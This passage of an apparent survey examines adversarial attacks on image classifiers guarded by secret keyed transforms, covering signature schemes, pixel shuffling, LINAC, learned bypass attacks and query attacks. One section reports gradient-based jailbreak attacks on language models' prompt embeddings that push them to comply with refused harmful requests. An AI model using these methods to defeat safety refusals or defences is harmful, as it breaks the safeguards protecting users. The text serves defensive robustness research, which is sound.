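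The main construction starts from any classifier that makes errors at some rate $\alpha$ on clean inputs and is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The data source attaches a digital signature to every input, along with the public key that verifies it. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so an attacker would have to change many bits to replace it. The new classifier checks the signature, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise passes it to the original classifier. An attacker with bounded computing power can still find a perturbation that would fool the original classifier, but cannot sign the result. Garg and colleagues prove that such an attacker succeeds with probability at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount, even with a perturbation budget proportional to the length of the input. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge the signature by exhaustive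 search, and so does at least as well as against the original classifier, using a slightly larger perturbation to change the signature.

In a second construction, the classifier never refuses an input. The data source attaches many copies of a signature to each input, valid for one class and invalid for the other, and the classifier answers "1" if any copy is valid. To change a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to spoil every copy, which takes more changes than the budget allows. To change a 0 into a 1, they would have to forge a signature. The error rate under attack is practically zero if the attacker is limited to feasible computation, and at least one half if their computing power is unlimited.

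The proofs are the first to show that computational hardness can, in principle, help robustness. They do not show that any practical image classifier has this protection, and the paper lists natural problems such as image classification as open. Both constructions change the task by adding signatures to the data, but a camera pointed at a street sign receives no such signature. The proofs measure the attacker's budget in changed bits, so they do not cover faint changes to every pixel under $\ell_\infty$.

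In Garg and colleagues' constructions, whoever produces the data signs it with a private key, and the classifier needs only the public key, so an attacker who steals the classifier gains nothing. A hidden transform's key, by contrast, has to be available inside the running system. A signature check also rejects a nearly correct forgery just as it rejects any other, whereas an attacker who knows 10% of a permutation gets roughly 10% of the effect of knowing all of it if the classifier responds smoothly to its inputs.

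Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Under mild conditions, any noticeable gap between what feasible and unlimited attackers can achieve implies that certain problems are hard in typical cases, not just in the worst case. A designer who wants to claim such a gap for a keyed image network would therefore need to identify a hard problem that every successful attack must solve. Recovering the exact key is not such a problem, because the attacker in the linear examples succeeds without recovering it.

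## Experiments that corrupt the gradient by a known amount

The linear model predicts that attack success rises gradually as the attacker's gradient improves, and that a large budget can make up for a poor gradient. Several experiments test this on real networks by attacking with a gradient of known quality and counting the successes. The experimenters corrupt the true gradient directly, estimate it through queries or take one from another model. None of them hides a transform, so the results show how success depends on the gradient, but not how the gradient depends on the attacker's estimate of a transform.

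### One step with some of the signs correct

Ilyas and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and computed the true gradient for each. They kept the correct sign for a chosen percentage of the input values and set the remaining signs by coin toss. The attack was a single sign step with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. Keeping the correct sign for a random 20% of the values was enough to fool the classifier on more than 60% of the images. About 60% of all the signs were correct in that case, because about half of the coin tosses also gave the correct sign.

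The 60% success rate is high partly because the attack had a large budget and the rate includes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Under the linear rule, keeping 20% of the effect at a budget of 0.05 is equivalent to having the exact gradient at 0.01. At the more common budget of 8/255, an attacker would need about 32% of the signs to do the same damage. Ilyas and colleagues do not name the classifier in this test. If it made about as many mistakes as the Inception v3 network that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used when they repeated the experiment, the success rate on correctly classified images was a little over 50%.

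Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly extended the test to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used networks without adversarial training and counted only the images that each network had classified correctly.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | $\ell_2$ budget | Correct before the attack, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 3 | 987 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 127/255 | 962 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 5 | 792 |

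Under $\ell_\infty$, attacks with correct signs for the 30% of input values with the largest gradient entries succeeded about 70% of the time on all three datasets. Success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was much lower under $\ell_2$, probably because the budgets are much tighter. A sign step spreads the $\ell_2$ budget evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so each value moves by only 2.3/255, compared with 12/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ test. Even with every sign correct, this step failed on 32% of the images.

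Both teams also compared knowing the signs of randomly chosen entries with knowing the signs of the largest ones. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% make up 58% of the total magnitude, so an attacker who knows their signs keeps about 58% of the effect, compared with 30% for randomly chosen entries. The advantage shrinks when the entries are similar in size. An attacker who has recovered part of a secret permutation cannot choose which signs to get right, so the curve for randomly chosen entries is more relevant.

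### Signs learned through queries

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also built an attack, SignHunter, for systems that return their loss. It starts with a guess at all the gradient's signs, flips them all, and undoes the flip if the loss falls. It then does the same for each half of the inputs, each quarter, and so on. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and tracked the share of correct signs and the cosine with the true gradient. With more queries, both measures rose and the attack succeeded on more images.

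A low final average cosine in these plots can mean that the attack was easy. Once an attack succeeded on an image, that image's gradient estimate stayed fixed for the rest of the plot. Under $\ell_\infty$, attacks on most images succeeded within the first few queries, so the average quality of the estimates stopped improving early.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, SignHunter fooled the network on every image after an average of 12 queries. Twelve queries are enough to test the whole image, its halves, its quarters and five of its eighths, so each sign still applies to a strip of at least 98 pixels. A very coarse pattern of signs is therefore enough at this budget.

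On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, SignHunter failed on 21% of the images, while a single step using the exact gradient signs failed on 32%. SignHunter can do better because it tests each set of signs at the full budget, so it measures the actual change in loss, including the effect of curvature. It can also take another step once it has worked through all the signs. An attacker who can query a system with a hidden transform has the same advantages, and may succeed more often than the alignment of the initial gradient estimate suggests.

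### Gradients borrowed from a surrogate

Coin tosses are an artificial source of error. A surrogate's gradient is wrong because the surrogate has learned a somewhat different function, which is closer to the situation of an attacker with the wrong transform. Demontis and colleagues measured how well such gradients worked. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the surrogates. The classifiers included linear models, small neural networks and random forests, with a more and a less strongly regularised version of each. (Regularisation penalises complicated functions during training.)

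For each pair of differentiable models, they measured alignment as the cosine between the two models' gradients, averaged over unmodified test images. They compared alignment with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under an attack with its own gradient. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, alignment and this ratio had a statistically significant correlation. Alignment also correlated with the similarity between the two attacks' perturbations. The results were similar for Android malware detection, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app and the relevant norm was $\ell_1$.

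Alignment is only a relative measure. The absolute effect under $\ell_2$ is the budget times the alignment times the length of the target's gradient, so two targets can have the same alignment with a surrogate and very different error rates under attack. When Demontis and colleagues compared two versions of the same type of classifier, the more strongly regularised one had smaller gradients and resisted attacks better. The comparison does not work across types, since one of the logistic classifiers had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. One reason is that doubling a loss doubles its gradient without moving the decision boundary. Success depends on the gradient's size relative to the loss increase needed to change the answer, and the margin already combines the two.

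Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, added curvature to the explanation. They trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10, saved copies throughout training, and used these copies to attack separately trained targets with a budget of 0.05. Copies from partway through training made the best surrogates. With one common attack, using a partly trained ResNet18 (a standard image network) as the surrogate reduced another ResNet18's accuracy to 2.23%, compared with 15.63% using the fully trained version.

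After the 30th pass through the training data, gradient similarity rose sharply and transfer improved. Later in training, transfer got worse, but in many cases similarity hardly fell. The curvature of the surrogate's loss was lower at the best stage than at the end, which could explain why transfer got worse without a matching fall in similarity. Miller and Vosoughi fitted a linear regression that predicts the target's accuracy under attack from gradient similarity, its square, curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture. It explained 68% of the variance. Every term was significant at p < .001, including the squared term, so accuracy did not fall in a straight line as similarity rose. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because successive copies of one network are not independent observations.

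### What newer measurements change

More recent work supports considering alignment and smoothness together. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) derives an upper bound on transfer that falls when either alignment or smoothness decreases. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate gradients to guide attacks that receive only labels, and its analysis links faster progress to a larger cosine between the surrogate and true gradients.

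Similarity between whole networks is a less reliable guide to attack transfer than gradient alignment. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared network-similarity scores with transfer success and found no attack for which the two correlated consistently across all models. Some of the highest correlations were for attacks built on AlexNet, an early image network, but the success rates of those attacks differed by only 0.07. Two networks can be similar overall and still respond differently to small changes to an image, so a defender should measure gradient alignment directly.

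The closest modern counterpart to the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues uses language models. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, trained a linear predictor to estimate a model's input gradient from its internal activations. They attacked the numerical vectors that represent a prompt's words, with the goal of making the model comply with a harmful request that it had refused. They then mixed the predicted gradient $\hat g$ with the exact one,

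$$g_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat g+\alpha\,g_{\text{exact}},$$

and took one sign step at each of seven values of $\alpha$, keeping every other setting the same.

On the JailbreakBench set of harmful requests, the attack on Llama 2 never succeeded with the predicted gradient alone. With 10% of the exact gradient mixed in, it succeeded on 6% of the requests, the same rate as with the exact gradient. Success on Qwen2.5 rose more, from 4% with the predicted gradient to 22% with the exact one. Ciosek and colleagues conclude that more evidence is needed to establish a universal threshold for sign agreement. The mixing weight also does not by itself measure knowledge, because a long gradient vector dominates a short one even at a low weight.

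A version of the attack that edits the text itself was far less sensitive to gradient errors. It uses the gradient only to propose replacement words and checks each proposal against the model's true loss. On HarmBench, another set of requests, the success rate against Qwen2.5 was 49.4% with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Random text succeeded 5.9% of the time. If an attacker can check candidates against the real system, a rough gradient may be as useful as an exact one.

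### Adversarially trained models

The early sign-corruption curves are all for ordinary networks, and none of the newer experiments repeats the test on an adversarially trained one. Other measurements suggest that the curve would be lower and that the attacker would need a better gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked a CIFAR-10 network from a public challenge, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. PGD with exact gradients reduced its accuracy to 45.71%, SignHunter with up to 5,000 queries per image reduced it to 47.16%, and the best transfer attack submitted to the challenge reduced it to 63.39%. Even an attacker with full knowledge fails on nearly half of the images, and so has no surplus budget to compensate for errors in the gradient. An attack that kept 20% of the effect would be equivalent to an exact attack with a budget of only 1.6/255.

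On ImageNet, *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that adding a robust surrogate improved transfer attacks by up to 6.42%, but success against the strongest defence was still at most 12.5%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than those built on ordinary ones, especially to other adversarially trained models. However, among defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds no link between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success. Miller and Vosoughi found that partly trained surrogates had no advantage when the models were robust.

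The linear formula may fit adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly altered copies. The cosine was 0.98 to 1.00 for robust models, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.64 for an ordinary ImageNet one. An attacker's gradient should therefore stay accurate over a longer step on a robust model.

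Cosines and sign counts are harder to interpret for these networks, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that robust classifiers have gradients concentrated near zero, which suggests that many pixels barely affect the classifier's output. Wrong signs on those pixels barely weaken an attack, whose success depends mostly on correct signs for the few sensitive pixels. Knowing the largest entries should therefore have a bigger advantage over knowing a random selection than it did in the early experiments.

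### Independent and structured errors

These curves are hard to apply to hidden transforms, mainly because the errors are of a different kind. Ilyas and colleagues set each sign they did not keep by a separate coin toss, so the errors average out in the same way on every image. An attacker with the wrong transform makes errors that depend on each other and on the image, so two attackers with the same number of correct signs can have very different success rates. The following table assumes that 60% of the signs are correct and that the gradient entries follow a bell curve.

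| Where the wrong signs fall | Share of the effect kept under $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|
| On the smallest 40% of entries | 0.74 |
| At random | 0.20 |
| On the largest 40% of entries | −0.40 |

Structured errors can also persist from step to step. If each sign has a 60% chance of being correct, independently in each gradient, an attacker who takes a majority vote over 11 gradients will get about 75% of the signs right, which raises the share of the effect from 0.20 to 0.51. PGD can benefit similarly if the errors are new at each step. An attacker with a fixed wrong permutation gets much the same errors every time, so repetition helps far less.

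Ciosek and colleagues' results show this contrast. The table gives success rates on HarmBench for one sign step and for ten steps of PGD.

| Model | Exact, 1 step | Exact, 10 steps | Predicted, 1 step | Predicted, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 72.1% | 11.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 49.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Extra steps roughly tripled attack success with exact gradients but gave little or no benefit with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the errors compound over several steps. On Llama 2, the predicted gradient looks almost as good as the exact one after one step but much worse after ten. A one-step curve can therefore understate how much a structured error hurts the attacker.

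Structure can also help the attacker, because neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the gradient within each square tile by its average and found that the result still had a fairly high cosine similarity to the original, even for large tiles. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* confirms that this holds when only the signs are kept. An attacker whose estimate places every pixel one position too far to the left may therefore still get many of the signs right. This depends on the defended system having such smooth gradients, which a network trained on shuffled pixels may not have.

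The sign-corruption experiments also compute the true gradient at the correct image and then corrupt its signs, so they leave out the error from evaluating the network at a wrongly transformed image.

### An experiment on the transform itself

To close this gap, an experimenter would need to vary the error in the transform and measure both the gradient and the attack success. Block-wise pixel shuffling is a suitable test case. The experimenter would train several networks, each with its own key, and give the attacker the weights and a permutation with from 0% to 100% of the positions correct, in steps of 5%. Each level below 100% would need many wrong permutations, some with errors at random positions and others with errors only between neighbouring pixels. The experimenter would then run one-step attacks and PGD on the same correctly classified images, at several budgets.

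For each image and step, the experimenter would record the cosine with the true gradient and the weighted share of correct signs. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence built from several input filters, defines a similar measure for the gradients through two filters, but squares the cosine. The experimenter should keep the plain cosine, because squaring hides whether the alignment is positive or negative.

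The key comparison is with a control attack that flips signs in the true gradient independently until it has the same retained share. If both attacks succeed equally often, the older curves can serve as curves over transform error once someone has measured the alignment for each level of knowledge. If they differ, two more attacks can help locate the cause. One would evaluate the network at the correctly shuffled image but map the gradient back with the wrong permutation. The other would evaluate it at the wrongly shuffled image but map the gradient back correctly. Running all these attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks would also supply the missing curve for robust models.

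## Keyed image transforms tested with the key withheld

Designers of keyed defences usually run a cruder test than the graded experiment outlined above. They keep the key secret, tell the attacker how the method works (knowledge level 2), and count how often attacks succeed. The results range from almost no successful attacks to total failure of the defence, sometimes for the same transform. This spread comes partly from whether the attacker has the trained weights or can see the live system's outputs, and the rest comes from the quality of the attack the tester devised.

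### Permuted pixels and flipped signs

Taran and colleagues tested their 2018 defence, which permutes all of an image's pixels using a key, on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The strongest attack they used, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. On MNIST, the $\ell_2$ version of this attack raised the error of an undefended network from 1% to 100%, but that of a network trained on permuted images only from 3% to 8.64%.

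This result is weak evidence that the key protects the network, because the team generated the adversarial images on ordinary networks, without any estimate of the permutation. In practice this is a level 0 attack, even though the stated attacker knows the method. In a follow-up, *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), the same group trained a second undefended network with the same architecture and data but different starting weights, and gave it images that fooled the first. Few of them fooled the second network, even though it had no key, so a low success rate in such a test is little evidence that a key works. The likely reason is that Carlini and Wagner's attack, at the setting the group used, stops as soon as it fools the network it is attacking. The perturbation is then usually too small to fool even a slightly different network, with or without a key.

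Permuting the whole image also destroys the relations between neighbouring pixels that image networks rely on. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues report that it raised the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 21% to 47%. They therefore applied the key to the discrete cosine transform of the image, which represents it as a weighted sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The key flips the signs of some of the weights on the finer patterns, and the system then converts the result back into pixels. The coarse content survives, so a network can still learn from it.

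The 2019 system trains several networks, each with its own key, and adds up their outputs. With twelve networks, its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 18.6%, compared with 21% for the single undefended network. Under the three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, its error was between 20.8% and 23.4%. The 2020 version, called key-based diversified aggregation, adds a filter for outlying pixels and an option to choose secretly which networks to count.

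In the 2018 paper, Taran and colleagues described the attack that would later matter most. The attacker trains a "bypass", a differentiable stand-in for the keyed block, and computes gradients through it. They argued that this was impossible without access to the values inside the running system, but an attacker who has the network's weights does not need those values.

### Keys inside the network

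*Sitatapatra* places its key inside the network, in two kinds of module that follow each convolutional layer. The first passes the layer's outputs through a secret polynomial. Training penalises results above a threshold, so clean images rarely produce them, and any image that does raises an alarm. The second module multiplies each channel of the layer's output by a secret constant between 0 and 1. The aim is to stop attacks from transferring between networks with different keys.

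In the CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet18, 50 steps of PGD reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 7.43%. The same images reduced the accuracy of a second network, which used a different key, from 93.58% to 60.94%. Changing the key therefore weakened the attack, but the second network still lost about a third of its accuracy. The alarm flagged only 0.29% of the perturbed images. In the test on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the second network's accuracy fell to 41.90%. The alarm caught more than 90% of perturbed images only when the perturbations were much larger.

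*Sitatapatra* also measures how well an attack works with a nearly correct key, which is rarely tested. It trained small digit classifiers with different polynomials and attacked each one with images made on the others. Two of the keys, $2x^2+3x+5<6$ and $2x^2+4x+5<6$, differ in one coefficient. Images made on the second network worked almost as well on the first, but the reverse was not true. A close key can evidently be good enough, but because of this asymmetry, no simple distance between two keys would predict how well an attack transfers.

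### Shuffling, flipping and encrypting blocks

Besides pixel shuffling, AprilPyone and Kiya proposed two transforms that change pixel values without moving them. In bit flipping, the key selects half of the positions in a block, and the defender inverts the brightness there from $x$ to $255-x$. FFX encryption selects positions in the same way but replaces their values using a lookup table. A cipher with its own password generates the table, which maps each brightness level to a number of up to three digits.

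In the best-known result, a network using FFX encryption with 4 × 4 blocks on CIFAR-10 reached 92.30% accuracy on clean images and 91.48% under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 46.44% under the same attack. The comparison favors the keyed network because its attacker had to run PGD with a made-up key, while the attacker of the adversarially trained network knew the whole model.

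AprilPyone and Kiya also designed adaptive attacks and ran them on all three transforms with 4 × 4 blocks. The table gives attack success rates on correctly classified images.

| How the attacker dealt with the missing key | Shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, tested on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random keys, tested on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| A random key improved by swapping entries | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
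| The improved key, with noise added after the transform and the transform then undone | 3.87% | 78.22% | – |
| EOT over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Transfer from a network trained with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

The swapping attack starts from a random key, tries swapping each pair of entries, and keeps a swap if it improves the network's accuracy on 128 images. A 4 × 4 block has 48 colour values, so there are 1,128 pairs to try per round and 11,280 in the ten rounds that AprilPyone and Kiya allowed. Accuracy can rise before the whole key is right, so the search could improve the key a little at a time instead of trying all of the about $3.2\times10^{13}$ keys that bit flipping has for this block size.

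FFX has as many patterns of selected positions as bit flipping, yet the same search made almost no progress against it, so the number of keys does not explain the difference, but the cipher's password may. AprilPyone and Kiya let the attacker assume any password, reasoning that the cipher's output has a fixed length. However, a different password would normally produce a different lookup table, so this attacker would have had wrong values even at the right positions.

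The results for different block sizes are further evidence against relying on key counts. Bit flipping with 2 × 2 blocks has only 924 possible keys, so an attacker with the weights could test them all, but PGD using a key the attacker made up succeeded on only 9.62% of images. The same attack succeeded on 98.98% of images with 16 × 16 blocks, which have more than $10^{229}$ possible keys.

### LINAC and its 64-bit key

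*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) contains the most thorough tests of a keyed defence. The DeepMind team proposed a new transform, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), and spent most of the paper attacking it.

LINAC trains a separate small network, called an implicit neural representation, on each image it receives. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour, so after training its weights encode the image. The key is a 64-bit random seed that sets the network's starting weights and the order in which the pixels are used in training. Training stops after ten passes through the image, or 320 update steps, which is too early for the network to reproduce the image exactly. LINAC then discards the network's colour output and records the 256 activations of its middle layer at every pixel.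 The main classifier receives these 256 numbers per pixel instead of the usual three colour values.

LINAC is deterministic once the key is fixed. It roughly doubles the computation needed to run the classifier. The classifier labels 93.08% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The attacker in these tests has the classifier's weights, the training data and every detail of the algorithm, but not the key. The attacker also cannot obtain the running system's outputs on new images, so attacks that normally query the target have to query a surrogate.

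Rusu and colleagues first tried to guess the key. They drew 100,000 keys at random, about one in every 180 trillion possible keys, and measured the classifier's accuracy with each one on 100 test images. The mean accuracy was around 30% and the best key reached 57%, compared with over 93% for the right key. Chance could explain much of the best score, because even if every wrong key had a true accuracy of 30%, the highest of 100,000 scores on 100 images could reach about 50%. A high score also doesn't mean that a key is close to the right one.

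The mean of 30% is above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Different keys must therefore produce representations with something in common, which an attacker might exploit using a surrogate.

### Attacks on LINAC from surrogates

Rusu and colleagues built perturbations on 23 surrogates and applied them to the real system. Ten were LINAC networks trained from scratch with the ten best wrong keys. Another ten used a modified LINAC that outputs the small network's last layer instead of its middle one. The last layer approximately reconstructs the original image, which makes these networks vulnerable to BPDA. The other three, one ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, did not use LINAC.

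The table gives LINAC's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly both unperturbed and under each of four attacks. The last row is for the parametric bypass approximation, which the next part explains.

| Source of the perturbations | Uses knowledge of LINAC | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary network | No | 81.91% | 86.06% |
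| Ten LINAC networks with wrong keys | Yes | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| A network adversarially trained under $\ell_\infty$ | No | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| Ten reconstruction-based networks | Yes | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| A network adversarially trained under $\ell_2$ | No | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| All 23 surrogates combined | Partly | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| The parametric bypass approximation | Yes | 35.32% | 61.23% |

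The networks that copied LINAC most closely, differing only in the key, were among the least effective sources of attacks. Attacks from each one alone left the real system with about 82% robust accuracy. The reconstruction-based networks copy LINAC less closely but have more usable gradients, and attacks from each one alone left between 62% and 65%. This fits the earlier finding that a smooth surrogate can produce stronger attacks than a more accurate one.

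An attack that required no knowledge of LINAC was surprisingly effective. Perturbations from the network adversarially trained under $\ell_2$ cut robust accuracy to 39.20% under $\ell_\infty$, much lower than either group of LINAC-based surrogates did. An evaluation that tried only level 2 surrogates would have reported robust accuracy of 51% or more.

An attack combining ten reconstruction-based surrogate networks succeeded on many images where each network alone had failed, so any report of a transfer attack should state the number of surrogates.

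### A bypass learned from the weights

The parametric bypass approximation (PBA) is the attack that Taran and colleagues had thought impossible without inside access. The attacker replaces the secret transform $t$ with an adjustable function $h_\psi$, freezes the stolen classifier $f$, and trains only the parameters $\psi$ to make the whole system classify the training images correctly:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,L\big(f(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big).$$

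The attacker never has to run $t$ or see any of its outputs. The defender trained $f$ on images transformed by $t$, so $f$ contains a good deal of information about what those images look like. The attacker can use the training labels to check whether $f$ correctly classifies the outputs of the substitute $h_\psi$. Once it does, the attacker runs PGD on $f(h_\psi(x))$, using $h_\psi$ in both the forward and backward passes, and applies the perturbation to the real system.

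With a trained bypass, the attacker also avoids computing gradients at a wrongly transformed image, because the network classifies the bypass's output confidently and correctly.

For block shuffling, Rusu and colleagues trained their own classifier with 4 × 4 blocks, which reached about 97% accuracy on clean images. The substitute was a single linear layer, initialised as the identity and applied to each block. The resulting attack, PBA, reduced robust accuracy to 0% under $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 and under $\ell_2$ at 0.5. The best of their other attacks left 69% robust accuracy under $\ell_2$, so without PBA the defence would have seemed fairly robust under that norm.

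The attack worked without recovering the key because it replaced a search through separate permutations with a smooth optimisation. A permutation of the 48 values in a block can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, so a linear layer with 48 × 48 = 2,304 adjustable numbers can represent it. These numbers can also take any value in between, so gradient descent can improve all of them together instead of testing one swap at a time. The final matrix need not be a permutation, because the attacker only needs a function that gives good enough gradients. The attack does not reveal the seed that generated the true permutation.

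AprilPyone and Kiya's swapping attack on the same transform succeeded 3.70% of the time, while PBA left no image correctly classified. Both attackers had the same knowledge and access (the weights, the algorithm and labelled images), so the gap comes from the method of attack. The two teams trained different classifiers, but that could hardly account for a gap of this size. The low figure in the original paper was due to a weak search procedure, but readers could easily have taken it as evidence that the secret key protected the model.

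### Why LINAC held out better

Rusu and colleagues attacked LINAC by replacing its transform, which trains a new network on every image, with a single convolutional layer of about 7,000 parameters. The classifier was slightly more accurate on clean test images with this substitute (95.35%) than with the real transform (93.08%). PGD fooled the classifier on every image when the substitute was in place, so the classifier had no robustness of its own. But when the team applied PBA perturbations to the real system, it still classified 35.32% of the images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ and 61.23% under $\ell_2$.

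The most likely explanation is that the transforms differ in structure. Block shuffling is linear and treats every block of every image the same way, so one small matrix can reproduce it exactly. LINAC is nonlinear, and its response to a change in one pixel depends on the rest of the image, because that pixel affects the training of the small network. A single convolution can produce inputs that the classifier labels correctly without responding to small changes as LINAC does, so high clean accuracy through a bypass does not guarantee accurate gradients.

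Plots of the decision boundaries around five test images support this account. The real system's boundaries look jagged, while the bypass's are much smoother and lie too close to some images and too far from others. This evidence is limited, since it covers only five images and each plot shows only two of 3,072 directions.

Robustness also depends on the transform losing information. When Rusu and colleagues trained the small network for 100 passes instead of ten and used its last layer, the reconstructions became precise, clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, and BPDA removed all the robustness. This version still had a secret 64-bit key, but the key gave no protection because the transform's output was nearly identical to the original image whichever key the defender chose.

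Rusu and colleagues do not claim that LINAC is robust, and 35.32% should be read as an upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker who has the weights but not the key. They tried only one simple form of bypass. A larger one, or one that copies part of LINAC's own procedure, might approximate the real gradients better. Combining several bypasses might also work better than using one, as it did with surrogates.

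### Queries that go through the real key

An attacker who can query the live system has an easier option. The method in *Square Attack* (2019) changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that move the classifier's scores toward a wrong answer. It uses no gradients, so a defence that only hides or distorts gradients does not stop it. Every query passes through the real transform with the real key, so the attacker can observe the transform's effect on the scores without knowing how it works.

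AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tested their own shuffling defence and the permutation of Taran and colleagues with the key withheld. They used three query attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, namely Square Attack (2,000 queries per image), SPSA and NATTACK. All three had success rates between 98.8% and 99.9% against both defences.

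Their earlier paper had reported something very different for two of these attacks on the same transform with the same block size and budget.

| Attack on 4 × 4 block shuffling | Success in the first paper | Success in the second paper |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 3.00% | 99.71% |
| NATTACK | 0.20% | 99.90% |

The jump comes from a change in the attacker's access, not from a stronger attack, since NATTACK ran for 500 iterations in the first paper and only 100 in the second. In the first paper, the attacker queries the protected model with a key of their own, so the queries go through the wrong transform and return misleading answers. In the second, the attacker sees what an ordinary user of the deployed system would see. Both papers call the setting "black-box", but only the second describes an attack on a working service.

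Vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, have the same weakness. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, applied block shuffling to one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.69% on clean images, 93.78% under a gradient attack without the key, and 0.43% under Square Attack.

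LINAC's figures do not cover this case because its threat model excludes attackers who can query the running system. Any LINAC service that returned scores to users would need a separate test.

### Ensembles of keyed models

AprilPyone and Kiya proposed a remedy in the same paper that exposed the problem. The defender trains nine networks with different keys and takes a majority vote of all nine to decide the final label. The defender returns only the scores of one network, which uses 16 × 16 blocks, and keeps the scores of the other eight, which use 2 × 2 blocks, hidden. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 95.56% of clean images correctly. Of those correctly classified images, SPSA succeeded on 8.90%, NATTACK on 1.73% and Square Attack on 0.82%. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) published the design with the same main figures in *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the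 earlier papers).

The protection comes mainly from separating the scores the attacker sees from the vote that decides the outcome. The attacker optimises against the public network, and the perturbation has to transfer to at least four of the others. It transfers poorly to networks with a different block size. When all nine networks used 2 × 2 blocks, SPSA's success rate rose to 58.33%.

An attacker who could see the outcome of the vote would not need to rely on transfer. Some attacks need only the final label, but none of the three that AprilPyone and Kiya ran is of this kind. Iijima and colleagues tested a related case, an ensemble of four keyed transformers that returns the average of its outputs. Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 98.27% to 1.54%, so having several keys made almost no difference once the attacker could see the combined output.

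Later defences hide more than the key or add randomness to address these weaknesses. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) accept that well-designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defence. For its replacement, they retrain only the first layer and the final classification layer of a public pretrained network on shuffled images. The defender keeps both layers and the key secret, so an attacker no longer has all the weights that PBA requires.

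The keyed image transform was tested on ImageNet with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that includes Square Attack, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 4/255. The attacks were run on surrogate models.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack built on the public pretrained network | Attack built with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier keyed network | 75.69% | 66.95% | 10.06% |
| Secret first and last layers, one key | 71.98% | 64.74% | 70.65% |

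The earlier defence did far worse here than in its original ImageNet tests. In those tests, PGD with an invented key and a budget of 8/255 succeeded on fewer than 7% of correctly classified images. A stronger suite of attacks here reduced the defence's accuracy to 10.06% at about half that budget.

For the new defence, the attacker who imitated it with a guessed key did worse than the one who ignored it. The simpler attack is also available at level 2, so robust accuracy there is at most 64.74%, and the higher figure owes more to the surrogate than to the defence. MaungMaung and colleagues also tested a version that picks one of five keys at random for each image. An attacker who used one invented key succeeded on 8.46% of correctly classified images, and one who averaged over five succeeded on 14.77%. They did not report attacks with more keys, and they say the method needs further testing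 against adaptive attacks.

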